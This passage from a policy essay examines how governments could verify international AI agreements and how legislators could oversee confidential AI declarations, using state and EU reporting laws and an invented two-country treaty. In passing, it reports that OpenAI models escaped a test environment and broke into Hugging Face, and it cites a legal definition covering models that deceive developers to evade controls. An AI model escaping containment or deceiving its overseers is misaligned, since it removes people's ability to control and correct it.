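| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much lower |
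| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the site fits in a 12-meter container | Very low |

Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if a government deliberately concealed it. They warn that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single open study, and that intelligence agencies may do better. MIRI's threshold of 16 chips is far below anything in the table, so the register would depend mostly on sales records, police work and informers inside each country for sites with fewer than a few hundred chips.

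A hidden site could also matter more than a few hidden warheads. On MIRI's assumptions, 16 chips would need two years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, while 10,000 chips at the same efficiency would need about 28 hours. If one secret run could produce a dangerous model, Robert Gates's 2010 argument that a small Russian violation would make little military difference would not apply to AI. People who think the danger is smaller, or that it requires much larger runs, can accept more uncertainty.

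Knowing where chips are does not show what they are used for. The same chips can run a model for customers one day and train a new one the next. Developers can also split a training run between several data centers, as Google did with one of its Gemini models, so an inspector at one site might see only part of it. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not yet verify rules on data center computations, but could after about five years of serious effort. They expected verification for AI in weapons to remain limited even then.

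One plan would put trusted checking equipment in data centers and run the sensitive analysis in a facility that both sides have inspected, so that each could confirm the other's claims without reading its code or data. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that such tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Baker and colleagues describe six separate ways to check, from features built into chips to staff interviews and whistleblower programs. They expect the technical methods to be open to cheating until researchers make much more progress. Interviews and whistleblower programs could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state that controls its scientists.

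Even with perfect access, officials would need rules for counting. The MIRI draft measures a computation's size in both a standard number format and the format actually used, then takes the higher figure. Otherwise a developer could make a run look smaller by changing how its chips store numbers. This resembles New START's rule that every bomber counts as one warhead, which settled arguments even though a bomber could carry more.

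Computation is also only a stand-in for danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) favors rules that ban dangerous AI directly, but argues that people understand the dangers too poorly to write them, so it settles for checking that chips are not doing large training runs. START similarly used launchers as a stand-in for warheads, but the relation between the two changed slowly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. A run that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need only about 10^24 in two years. A legislator who saw the same total in two annual declarations could miss a large increase in the abilities of the AI that computation could produce.

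*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Baker's earlier claim that, with preparation, the difficulties of verifying AI rules could fall to levels that nuclear arms control had managed, but it also stresses the limits of the comparison. The claim is most plausible for chips, which are physical goods made in a few places. It is weakest for test results and safeguards, which a government can list but which have no natural unit, so a model with ten safeguards may be less well protected than one with two.

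### Company reports in California, New York and the EU

Companies already have to send governments some of the information that AI declarations would contain. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to resemble California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

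| Law | Who files | Who reads the filings | What stays private | What the legislature gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; those with revenue above $500 million have extra duties | California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries of risk assessments | From 2027, a yearly report on incidents, with names removed and figures combined |
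| RAISE Act | Mainly large developers, on similar terms | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Trade secrets and information that could endanger safety, under the state's general records law | The office's annual reports |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10^25 operations | The Commission's AI Office and, for some filings, national authorities | Trade secrets, source code and material affecting public or national security | Periodic Commission reports on how the law is working |

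In California, large developers must normally send the state a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries are the closest thing in the law to a confidential declaration, because they can cover models the public has never seen. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's public records law does not apply to the summaries or the incident reports.

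The Office of Emergency Services may pass either kind of document to the Legislature, but need not. Before doing so, it must weigh the risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Its required yearly report to legislators covers incidents but not the summaries on internal use. Only a handful of companies are large enough to have the extra duties, so it may be hard to keep them anonymous. If one company had one serious incident in a year, any useful detail in the report could identify it.

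The definition of an incident also limits what the state learns. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The other categories require actual harm, such as injuries after someone steals a model's weights. When OpenAI's models got out of a test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, the company's lawyers could have argued about whether the law required a report.

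New York's deadline for reporting an incident is shorter, at 72 hours. Its new office has not yet received any incident reports under the act. Legislators will be able to read the office's annual reports, whose usefulness will depend on how much the office leaves out.

The EU asks for more technical detail. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the 10^25 mark, or soon will, and the Commission publishes a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk. Developers must keep documentation, including the computation used in training, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The act requires officials to keep trade secrets and source code confidential, and does not give members of the European Parliament access to individual files. The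 Commission must send Parliament a general evaluation of the law by August 2029 and every four years after that. Members can seek confidential papers under a 2010 agreement between Parliament and the Commission, but access depends on negotiating each request.

The EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. The state laws regulate companies and do not give legislators access to the federal government's classified work. All three laws therefore omit part of what a treaty between rival powers would most need to cover. They also require much less than the MIRI draft, whose reporting threshold for training runs is a thousand times lower than the EU's and ten thousand times lower than California's.

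### What Congress has heard

The federal government also asks developers for information, but they don't have to provide it. An executive order of June 2, 2026 invited companies to submit advanced models to the government for testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. It also told officials to write a framework for the tests. The White House finished it in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

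On August 3, shortly after Anthropic had to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, five Democratic senators wrote to senior officials about the administration's restrictions on access to advanced models. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary (MeriTalk, *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). Two days later, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described the government's safety work with companies as secret. On October 6, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that Democrats were still asking about the framework. Some members may have seen it privately, but the public record does not show this.

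Congress has received at least two classified briefings about particular AI companies' models. On April 23, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models and the implications for cybersecurity, according to Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026), citing Axios. Anthropic was holding back its Mythos Preview model at the time because it feared people would use it to exploit security flaws. A committee aide said the discussions also touched on a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale.

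In the closed hearings on New START in 2010, senators could compare intelligence officials' answers with the formal estimate those officials had written. In the April 2026 briefings, the companies described their own products and had an interest in seeming both capable and careful. Nothing on the public record suggests that the aides had an independent assessment to check those descriptions against. The aides could still ask questions that a published report would not have answered.

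Some private meetings were not described as classified. On March 18, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, met members of both parties on the same committee behind closed doors to discuss how rivals can copy advanced systems (Thomas 2026, *Anthropic's Clark Briefs Lawmakers Amid Suit*). Another briefing, in the same week as the OpenAI and Anthropic sessions, included demonstrations of models whose safeguards had been removed. August Pfluger, a Republican from Texas, was able to publicly call what he saw "very scary" and describe how little typing the demonstrations took.

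On September 14 the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, demanded something broader, a classified briefing for the whole Senate. According to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026), he wanted senior officials to explain how they were testing powerful models, restricting technology transfers to China and preparing for cyberattacks that use AI. There appears to be no public report that it took place. Senators from both parties were also working on a bill to make companies test for catastrophic dangers and report them, but they had not published a text by September, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

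## A tiered scheme of legislative access to AI declarations, tested against 2010

One classified briefing, like the one Schumer wanted, would tell senators only what officials chose to say that day. If governments exchanged AI declarations for years, legislators would need rules on who reads them, when, and what each reader may say afterwards. No government appears to have written such rules, so the agreement below is an illustration with two invented countries and invented numbers. Some of its access rules draw on existing practice or on scholarship about intelligence and trade. Applying them to AI is conjecture, and the remaining rules are suggestions.

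### An invented agreement

Arden and Velia are rivals with large AI industries. They agree to declare every computing site with at least 10,000 H100 chips or their equivalent, and every training run above 10^25 operations. Inspectors from both countries must test any model from a run above 10^26 operations before its release. Each government updates its declaration every 90 days.

In their study of verification, Baker and colleagues also assume that a government reports on itself, someone else then checks the report, and enforcement may follow. They point out that a government can avoid being caught by refusing to cooperate, and that a treaty can treat the refusal itself as a breach. Arden and Velia treat any refusal that lasts more than 30 days as a breach. In 2022 Russia used a clause of New START to exempt all its sites from inspection.

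Arden's legislature resembles the US Congress, and its upper house must consent to the agreement by a two-thirds vote. The agreement and Arden's own law set four levels of access.

| Reader | What they see | When | What they may say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Total chips at declared sites, number of declared runs, number of inspections, a yearly statement of confidence | Totals at signature, then every 90 days | Anything |
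| All legislators | The public figures, the share of computing time that each country has accounted for, the intelligence estimate, the panel's findings | Before the vote, then within ten days of each exchange | How they judge the agreement and how confident they are, but no secret figures |
| A panel of 20 legislators with six cleared technical staff | Chips and their use at each site, details of each run, inspection reports | On the day the government receives them | Everything relevant to other legislators in a secure room; agreed statements and dissents to the public |
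| Inspectors | The sites themselves, and code and data under supervision | During visits | Findings to both governments and to the panel; nothing to the public |

The panel has members from the foreign affairs, defense and intelligence committees. *Congressional Oversight of Modern Warfare* (Hathaway et al., 2021) recommends overlapping membership and joint briefings for subjects that cross committee boundaries. Nobody in the legislature receives exact coordinates, source code or model weights, because few questions about compliance depend on them.

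These rules are stricter than those of 2010 in one respect, because a legislator outside the panel must ask in writing for the details of a site. In 2010, any senator could read the intelligence estimate and the committee leaders' classified letters. The House Intelligence Committee has a similar procedure for other members of the House, according to *Testimony of Heidi Kitrosser* (2008), a law professor's evidence to a Senate subcommittee.

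### What the panel could find

Velia declares 200,000 chips in the spring and 200,000 again in the summer. The panel sees where they are and how Velia says it used them. The table gives use in chip-days, where one chip-day is one chip available for one day.

| Site in Velia | Chips, spring | Chips, summer | Chip-days available, summer | Chip-days Velia accounts for | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
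| Northgate | 80,000 | 80,000 | 7,200,000 | 6,840,000 | 5% |
| Harbor | 60,000 | 30,000 | 2,700,000 | 2,565,000 | 5% |
| Riverside | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1,800,000 | 1,710,000 | 5% |
| Hilltop | 10,000 | 10,000 | 900,000 | 855,000 | 5% |
| Army base | 30,000 | 60,000 | 5,400,000 | 3,780,000 | 30% |
| All sites | 200,000 | 200,000 | 18,000,000 | 15,750,000 | 12.5% |

The public sees no change. Every legislator can see that the unexplained share rose from 5 percent in the spring to 12.5 percent in the summer, an increase that repairs might explain. The panel can also see that Velia moved 30,000 chips from Harbor to an army base, where inspectors have less access, and that the whole increase comes from that base.

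The panel's staff can also estimate how much the missing time matters. If 5 percent is normal, the base is missing 1.35 million chip-days too many. At 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed MIRI's researchers assume, a chip performs about 8.6 × 10^19 operations a day. The excess chip-days would be enough for about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, or one undeclared run above the testing threshold.

Baker and colleagues call this method compute accounting, and it requires a government to show that permitted activities explain all its large-scale use of chips. Someone reading the national totals can do a crude version, but a run of 10^26 operations would take only about 6 percent of Velia's computing time in a quarter, and ordinary variation could hide it.

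The panel could also notice a run that Velia had divided in two. Suppose Velia declares seven runs above 10^25 operations and none above 10^26. The details show two runs of 6 × 10^25 each, the second of which began the day after the first ended and continued training the same model. Together they exceed the testing threshold. Velia may have broken the agreement or may have read it differently, depending on whether the text counts further training as a new run.

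None of this would prove cheating. The gap at the army base could be innocent, since 30,000 chips waiting in crates for 45 days would also lose exactly 1.35 million chip-days. The panel would next ask for an inspection.

Inspectors might have better tools than a visit and a list of serial numbers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data center's computing clusters and the outside world. The records would be raw evidence of how the chips were used, and inspectors could compare them with the declaration. The proposal does not cover undeclared chips.

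The panel could also study Velia's five declared sites for years without learning of a sixth. Baker and colleagues warn that a cheat will choose the weakest check, so the chance of detection is only as good as that check. The panel would therefore need the intelligence estimate as well as the declarations. Careful accounts from the five known sites could make its members too confident.

### Data before the vote

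In 2010 senators voted three months before Russia had to supply its first figures. Arden and Velia exchange their national totals on the day they sign, and Arden's intelligence agencies compare Velia's figures with their own estimates before legislators vote. The totals are unconfirmed, but legislators could at least ask about a large discrepancy.

Velia would be less willing to hand over its full list of sites at signature, since the list would still show an adversary where to strike if the legislature rejected the agreement. Velia could instead give Arden a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code computed from it. The code would reveal nothing about the sites, but it would no longer match if Velia changed the list after the vote. Legislators would still vote without seeing the sites, but they would know that Velia could not change the list undetected in response to the debate.

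Arden's resolution of consent also requires reports every 90 days and a second vote after a year, when inspectors will have visited the sites. The second vote would let legislators act on the new information. But Velia might hold back during the first year because it could not be sure that Arden would stay, and opponents in Arden would get two chances to defeat the agreement. A rule that the agreement continues unless a majority votes to leave would make the second vote harder for opponents to win.

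Legislators are in the best position to obtain documents before they consent. The European Parliament learned this in its disputes with the Council, which represents the EU's national governments. *Not Worth the Net Worth?* (Rosén and Stie, 2017) reports that the Council agreed to wider access to classified papers only after Parliament had refused its consent to two international agreements, complaining that it lacked information. Parliament could also go to court, and judges annulled two agreements on transferring captured pirates because the Council had not kept it informed.

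### Summaries, staff and time

In 2010, the officials who wanted the Senate to approve New START wrote the summary of its negotiating record. Arden's panel receives the declarations and inspection reports in the same form the government receives them, along with an index of everything exchanged.

The index matters because legislators cannot ask for a document they don't know exists. Under a 2002 agreement on security and defense papers, members of the European Parliament had to choose documents from a list that was itself classified. Jane Harman, once the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, described a similar problem with oral briefings: "You have to play 20 questions" (quoted in *Congress Must Strengthen National Security Oversight*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight).

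Raw documents would be of little use to legislators who could not read a table of chip-days, so the panel hires six technical staff, such as engineers and former inspectors. They work for all 20 members, because POGO found that committee staff largely reflect the interests of the chair or the senior minority member who chose them. The R Street Institute (2018), another think tank, likewise wanted individual members of the House Intelligence Committee to have more freedom to pursue matters they thought important.

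If each adviser cost $300,000 a year, the six would cost $1.8 million, which is tiny next to the intelligence agencies' resources. POGO's testimony *Need for Expanded Clearances for Congressional Staffers* compared an $80 billion intelligence budget request with the $4.7 billion that Congress spent on itself. Finding the advisers would be harder than paying them, since AI companies and the agencies would want to hire the same experts.

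The government may also resist giving staff access. In her testimony, Kitrosser argued that legislators often need staff to understand complex secret programs, but that insisting on staff could make officials disclose less. She proposed a legal presumption that staff may see whatever Congress is entitled to see. Officials could object, but they would have to give written reasons and negotiate terms with the legislators. Kathleen Clark, another law professor, argued that committee leaders who receive restricted briefings should be free to consult cleared staff. Point of Order (2011), a blog on the law of Congress, largely agreed.

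Staff cannot make a busy legislator attend to the material. Kitrosser also suggested that members confirm in writing that they have received secret information and, if they wish, note what they did about it. These records could later be used to find out who had followed up a warning. She wanted the requirement to be vague and undemanding, because a burdensome one might discourage compliance. A signature still wouldn't prove that anyone had read 100 pages carefully, so Arden's panel asks each member to question the staff about one site every quarter, though some members would treat this as a chore.

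The record of past reforms is discouraging. According to a Hoover Institution essay on weak intelligence oversight, a proposal to combine committees' powers over policy and spending "quietly and quickly died". In 2010 a commission on weapons of mass destruction found that congressional reforms on intelligence and homeland security were still falling short.

### When two informed readers disagree

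A dispute like the one between Feinstein and Bond could easily arise over Velia's army base. Suppose both leaders of the panel think a gap that large would appear 90 percent of the time if Velia were cheating and 20 percent of the time if it were honest. They would then agree that the gap is 4.5 times as likely if Velia is cheating.

The chairwoman and her deputy could still disagree widely about Velia. If she put the chance of cheating at 5 percent before seeing the evidence, she should now put it at about 19 percent. If he started at 30 percent, he should now be at about 66 percent. She would then tell the public that Velia was probably honest, and he would say it was probably cheating, even though they agreed about everything in the secret file.

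Arden therefore requires the two leaders to publish separate answers to the same three questions every year: how likely Velia's declared total is to be right to within 5 percent, how likely Arden would be to discover a secret run above 10^26 operations before Velia released the model, and how strongly that year's evidence points towards cheating. They answer in agreed terms, such as high, moderate and low confidence, and can add a dissent that reveals no secrets.

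The public could then see whether the leaders disagreed about the evidence or about Velia's character. Voters can judge Velia's character about as well as many legislators can. There is a precedent for this kind of statement: in 1992 the Senate Intelligence Committee publicly reported low confidence in some parts of START monitoring.

A low rating would tell Velia where Arden is weak, and a sudden change would warn Velia that Arden had noticed something. Fixed dates and questions would help, because the leaders would publish answers even in years when nothing had changed. They could also use broad ratings that combine several sites and methods. Both precautions would make the statements less informative, and with yearly statements, a change in the evidence could go unreported for months.

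### Leaks

Every extra reader adds to the risk of a leak. If each reader independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among the panel's 26 readers would be about 2.6 percent a year. If all 535 members of a legislature the size of Congress read the same papers, it would be about 41 percent. Real leaks are not independent, and nobody knows the true rate, but the calculation shows why Arden keeps site details within a small group.

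Fear of leaks has long been an argument for limiting oversight. Eric Posner, a law professor, wrote in a review that the founders gave foreign affairs to the executive partly because they expected a divided Congress to leak. Kitrosser responded to such concerns that Congress has a reliable record and that the executive branch itself often leaks secrets for political reasons. In *Congress's Right to Counsel in Intelligence Oversight*, Clark reviewed past disclosures by Congress and concluded that the main danger came from members, not staff. If she is right, six advisers would add less risk to a panel of 20 legislators than six more legislators would.

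Selective leaks, like the two November 2010 stories about spy satellites, are harder to deal with. If a panel could issue corrections and had denied a few false stories, people would take its silence about the next one as confirmation. The panel could safely say only that a story left out relevant evidence, which is true of nearly every leak.

Kitrosser describes a formal procedure the Senate already has for publishing secrets in serious cases. The Intelligence Committee votes for disclosure and notifies the President, who has five days to object in writing. If he objects, the full Senate can debate disclosure in closed session and then vote in public. As of 2008, neither house had ever used its version of the procedure.

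According to an article in Just Security, an online forum on national security law, the Constitution allows either house of Congress to publish classified information over the President's objection. The article criticized the White House for trying to weaken that power in 2018, during a dispute over a House Intelligence Committee memo. In Arden, the power would cover the government's own assessments, but legislators would break the agreement if they voted to publish Velia's data.

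### Declarations that go out of date

Senators voted on New START with an intelligence estimate about six months old. An AI estimate of the same age would be much more out of date. On the trend that MIRI's draft cites, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about 1.7 in six months. A threshold that looked strict when an AI agreement was signed could permit dangerous models two years later.

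Arden's law therefore requires the agencies to update the estimate within 90 days before any vote, and the agreement requires 30 days' notice before a run above 10^26 operations begins. A joint commission reviews the thresholds every six months, and the panel's leaders hear about any proposed change before the commission meets. Constant revision would take up analysts' time, and each review would give opponents a chance to reopen the whole agreement. Companies would also struggle to plan a project if the limits could change partway through.

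The same trend makes some old declarations safe to publish. Kitrosser suggested that secret information given to the intelligence committees should normally become public after 5 to 10 years, unless officials could justify a longer delay. She thought legislators would take oversight more seriously if they expected their records to become public. For training runs, two or three years may be enough. After two years, matching a model's abilities would take a ninth as much computation, so a rival would learn little from the old figure.

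Site locations stay sensitive much longer, because a data center may stand for decades. The agreement therefore publishes run totals after two years and keeps site details closed. Velia may still refuse, since a long series of totals could show how quickly its researchers were improving. Publication would let Arden's voters compare a legislator's public claims with the figures the legislator had seen, often before the next election.

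### Secrets that belong to someone else

To avoid a repeat of the 2015 dispute over the Iran inspection arrangements, Arden and Velia set the rules for legislative access in the text of their agreement. Each government receives a full copy of the other's declaration and may show it to named legislators and their cleared staff. The two governments also agree in advance which totals either may publish, as the parties to New START did.

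Without such a clause, whoever supplied a document could block legislators from reading it. Rosén and Stie describe the principle of originator control, under which third parties, including EU countries, may refuse to let the EU disclose documents they gave it. Permission to read may also not be enough. All members of the European Parliament eventually got access to papers from the EU's trade talks with the United States. One of them, Heidi Hautala, had complained in 2014 that the rules stopped members from analyzing the agreement in detail with their advisers and colleagues.

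The release clause has to apply to both sides. If Arden's panel may read Velia's data, then Velia's legislators may read Arden's, and Arden cannot expect those legislators to be independent of their government. Arden would have to assume that Velia could use anything in Arden's declaration for espionage. That would give Arden a reason to declare less detail, which would leave its own panel with less of Velia's data to check.

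Companies own much of the rest. They would have to consent to panel access as a condition of running a large site, and they might respond by writing as little as possible. The panel could accept code names for developers, though in a country with four or five large developers the real names would not be hard to guess.

Domestic law could supply some of the same information without the treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to banks, which must know their customers and report to regulators. Arden could require the same of its cloud companies and let the panel read the reports. But an organization that owns its chips, as the army base in Velia would, does not go through a cloud company.

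### Is secret oversight democratic oversight?

Even if all these rules worked, 20 legislators would know things they could not tell their voters, which many scholars think weakens accountability. The standard American example is the warrantless surveillance program that President George W. Bush began after the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to Kitrosser (2008), in *Congressional Oversight of National Security Activities*, the administration had told only the eight leaders of Congress and its intelligence committees before the press revealed the program in 2005. Critics said these leaders had no way to act on what they learned. Clark reports that Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, felt unable to consult even the committee's lawyers.

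Rosén and Stie ask whether secret access gives parliament power over the executive, whether the informed members represent the others, and whether citizens can judge what their representatives did. They conclude from documents and 34 interviews that it strengthened the European Parliament against the Council but did much less for relations between informed members and the rest, or between representatives and citizens. The 2002 agreement let only five members read the most sensitive defense papers, and the criteria for choosing them were mostly unpublished. The 2014 agreement was better because it used regular committees, whose membership reflects the strength of the parties.

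Rosén and Stie's strongest evidence is about how reading classified documents limits what members can say afterwards. A former member of the group of five compared its work to a "bad le Carré-novel". Members had to leave their phones outside and could take no notes. The documents sometimes contained information that the press had already published, but once members had read it in classified form, they were no longer free to discuss it. Another interviewee found it useful to check what other sources said, but hard to speak freely afterwards for fear of leaking. Rosén and Stie called this a "muzzle" and thought Parliament risked looking like a "runaway guardian". According to the ECPR, a European association of political scientists, some parliaments refuse secret information to keep their freedom to debate.

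Sagar (2013), a political theorist, is more pessimistic about oversight itself in *Secrets and Leaks*, his study of state secrecy. He argues that legislators lack access to the relevant information and cannot easily judge how much harm disclosure would do. Letting a few of them read everything would only shift the public's suspicion to them, because "their own conduct as overseers is shielded from public view" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books). He also thinks these overseers could rarely uncover what a president had decided to hide, since the executive controls the flow of information.

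Defenders of secret oversight reply that it should be compared with what legislators would otherwise know. Before the two intelligence committees began work in 1976 and 1977, Congress generally trusted the agencies to regulate themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. The think tank CNAS (2019) calls the committees a proxy for the two houses. In a 1993 passage quoted by CNAS, former CIA director Robert Gates wrote that intelligence professionals saw oversight as a protection against "misuse of the Agency by executive authority". Rosén and Stie partly agree, arguing that even if secret access falls short of democracy, it makes secrets "shallower" because more people with different views know them and can raise objections.

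In *Democracy Declassified*, the political scientist Michael Colaresi offers a different defense, arguing that leaders will be more careful with secrecy if they expect a credible investigation later. Good Authority's *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* summarizes his examples: the Watergate scandal, which forced Richard Nixon to resign, and the Iran-Contra affair, which made Ronald Reagan less popular and derailed some of his legislative agenda. Helga Hernes, who once led Norway's parliamentary oversight committee, welcomed the book but noted that most citizens and politicians have little desire to know secrets.

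That lack of interest seems to me the most serious problem for any defense of the panel.

Kitrosser explains why legislators share it. Their work on secret programs stays hidden from voters, the subjects are complicated, and anyone who demands disclosure risks being accused of helping the enemy. Rosén's *Contestation and Co-optation* (2018) found that most members of the European Parliament rarely question how the executive handles secrecy in external relations. Published statements of confidence and dated releases would give Arden's panel members something to show voters, but they would not make voters care.

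The events of 2010 suggest that secrecy silences legislators less when a vote is coming. Bond and Feinstein could still announce their positions and give many of their reasons. The objection applies more strongly to the years after consent, when the panel reads a report every quarter and nobody has to take a position.

Arden could further ease the limits on what members may say by letting them keep discussing anything they knew from public sources before they read the secret papers. Members would record this knowledge in advance. A foreign analyst could still learn something by noticing which subjects a member stopped discussing after visiting the secure room.

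Sagar's doubt about access applies less to declarations than to covert programs. Arden's government could hide a surveillance program completely, but Velia would know what Arden had declared, and the inspectors would report to the panel as well as to the two governments. An official who altered a figure would risk exposure by Velia or the inspectors, whom he did not control. The government could still hide its own intelligence about undeclared sites, for which the panel would have no second source.

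Colaresi's argument has the opposite weakness. The prospect of an investigation may restrain a leader who fears disgrace, but the investigation itself would come too late if a secret training run did irreversible harm. For runs above the testing threshold, the panel would therefore need to raise any objection during the 30 days before the run began. Its members could tell the public that their confidence in Velia had fallen to low, but not that the reason was 30,000 chips at an army base.
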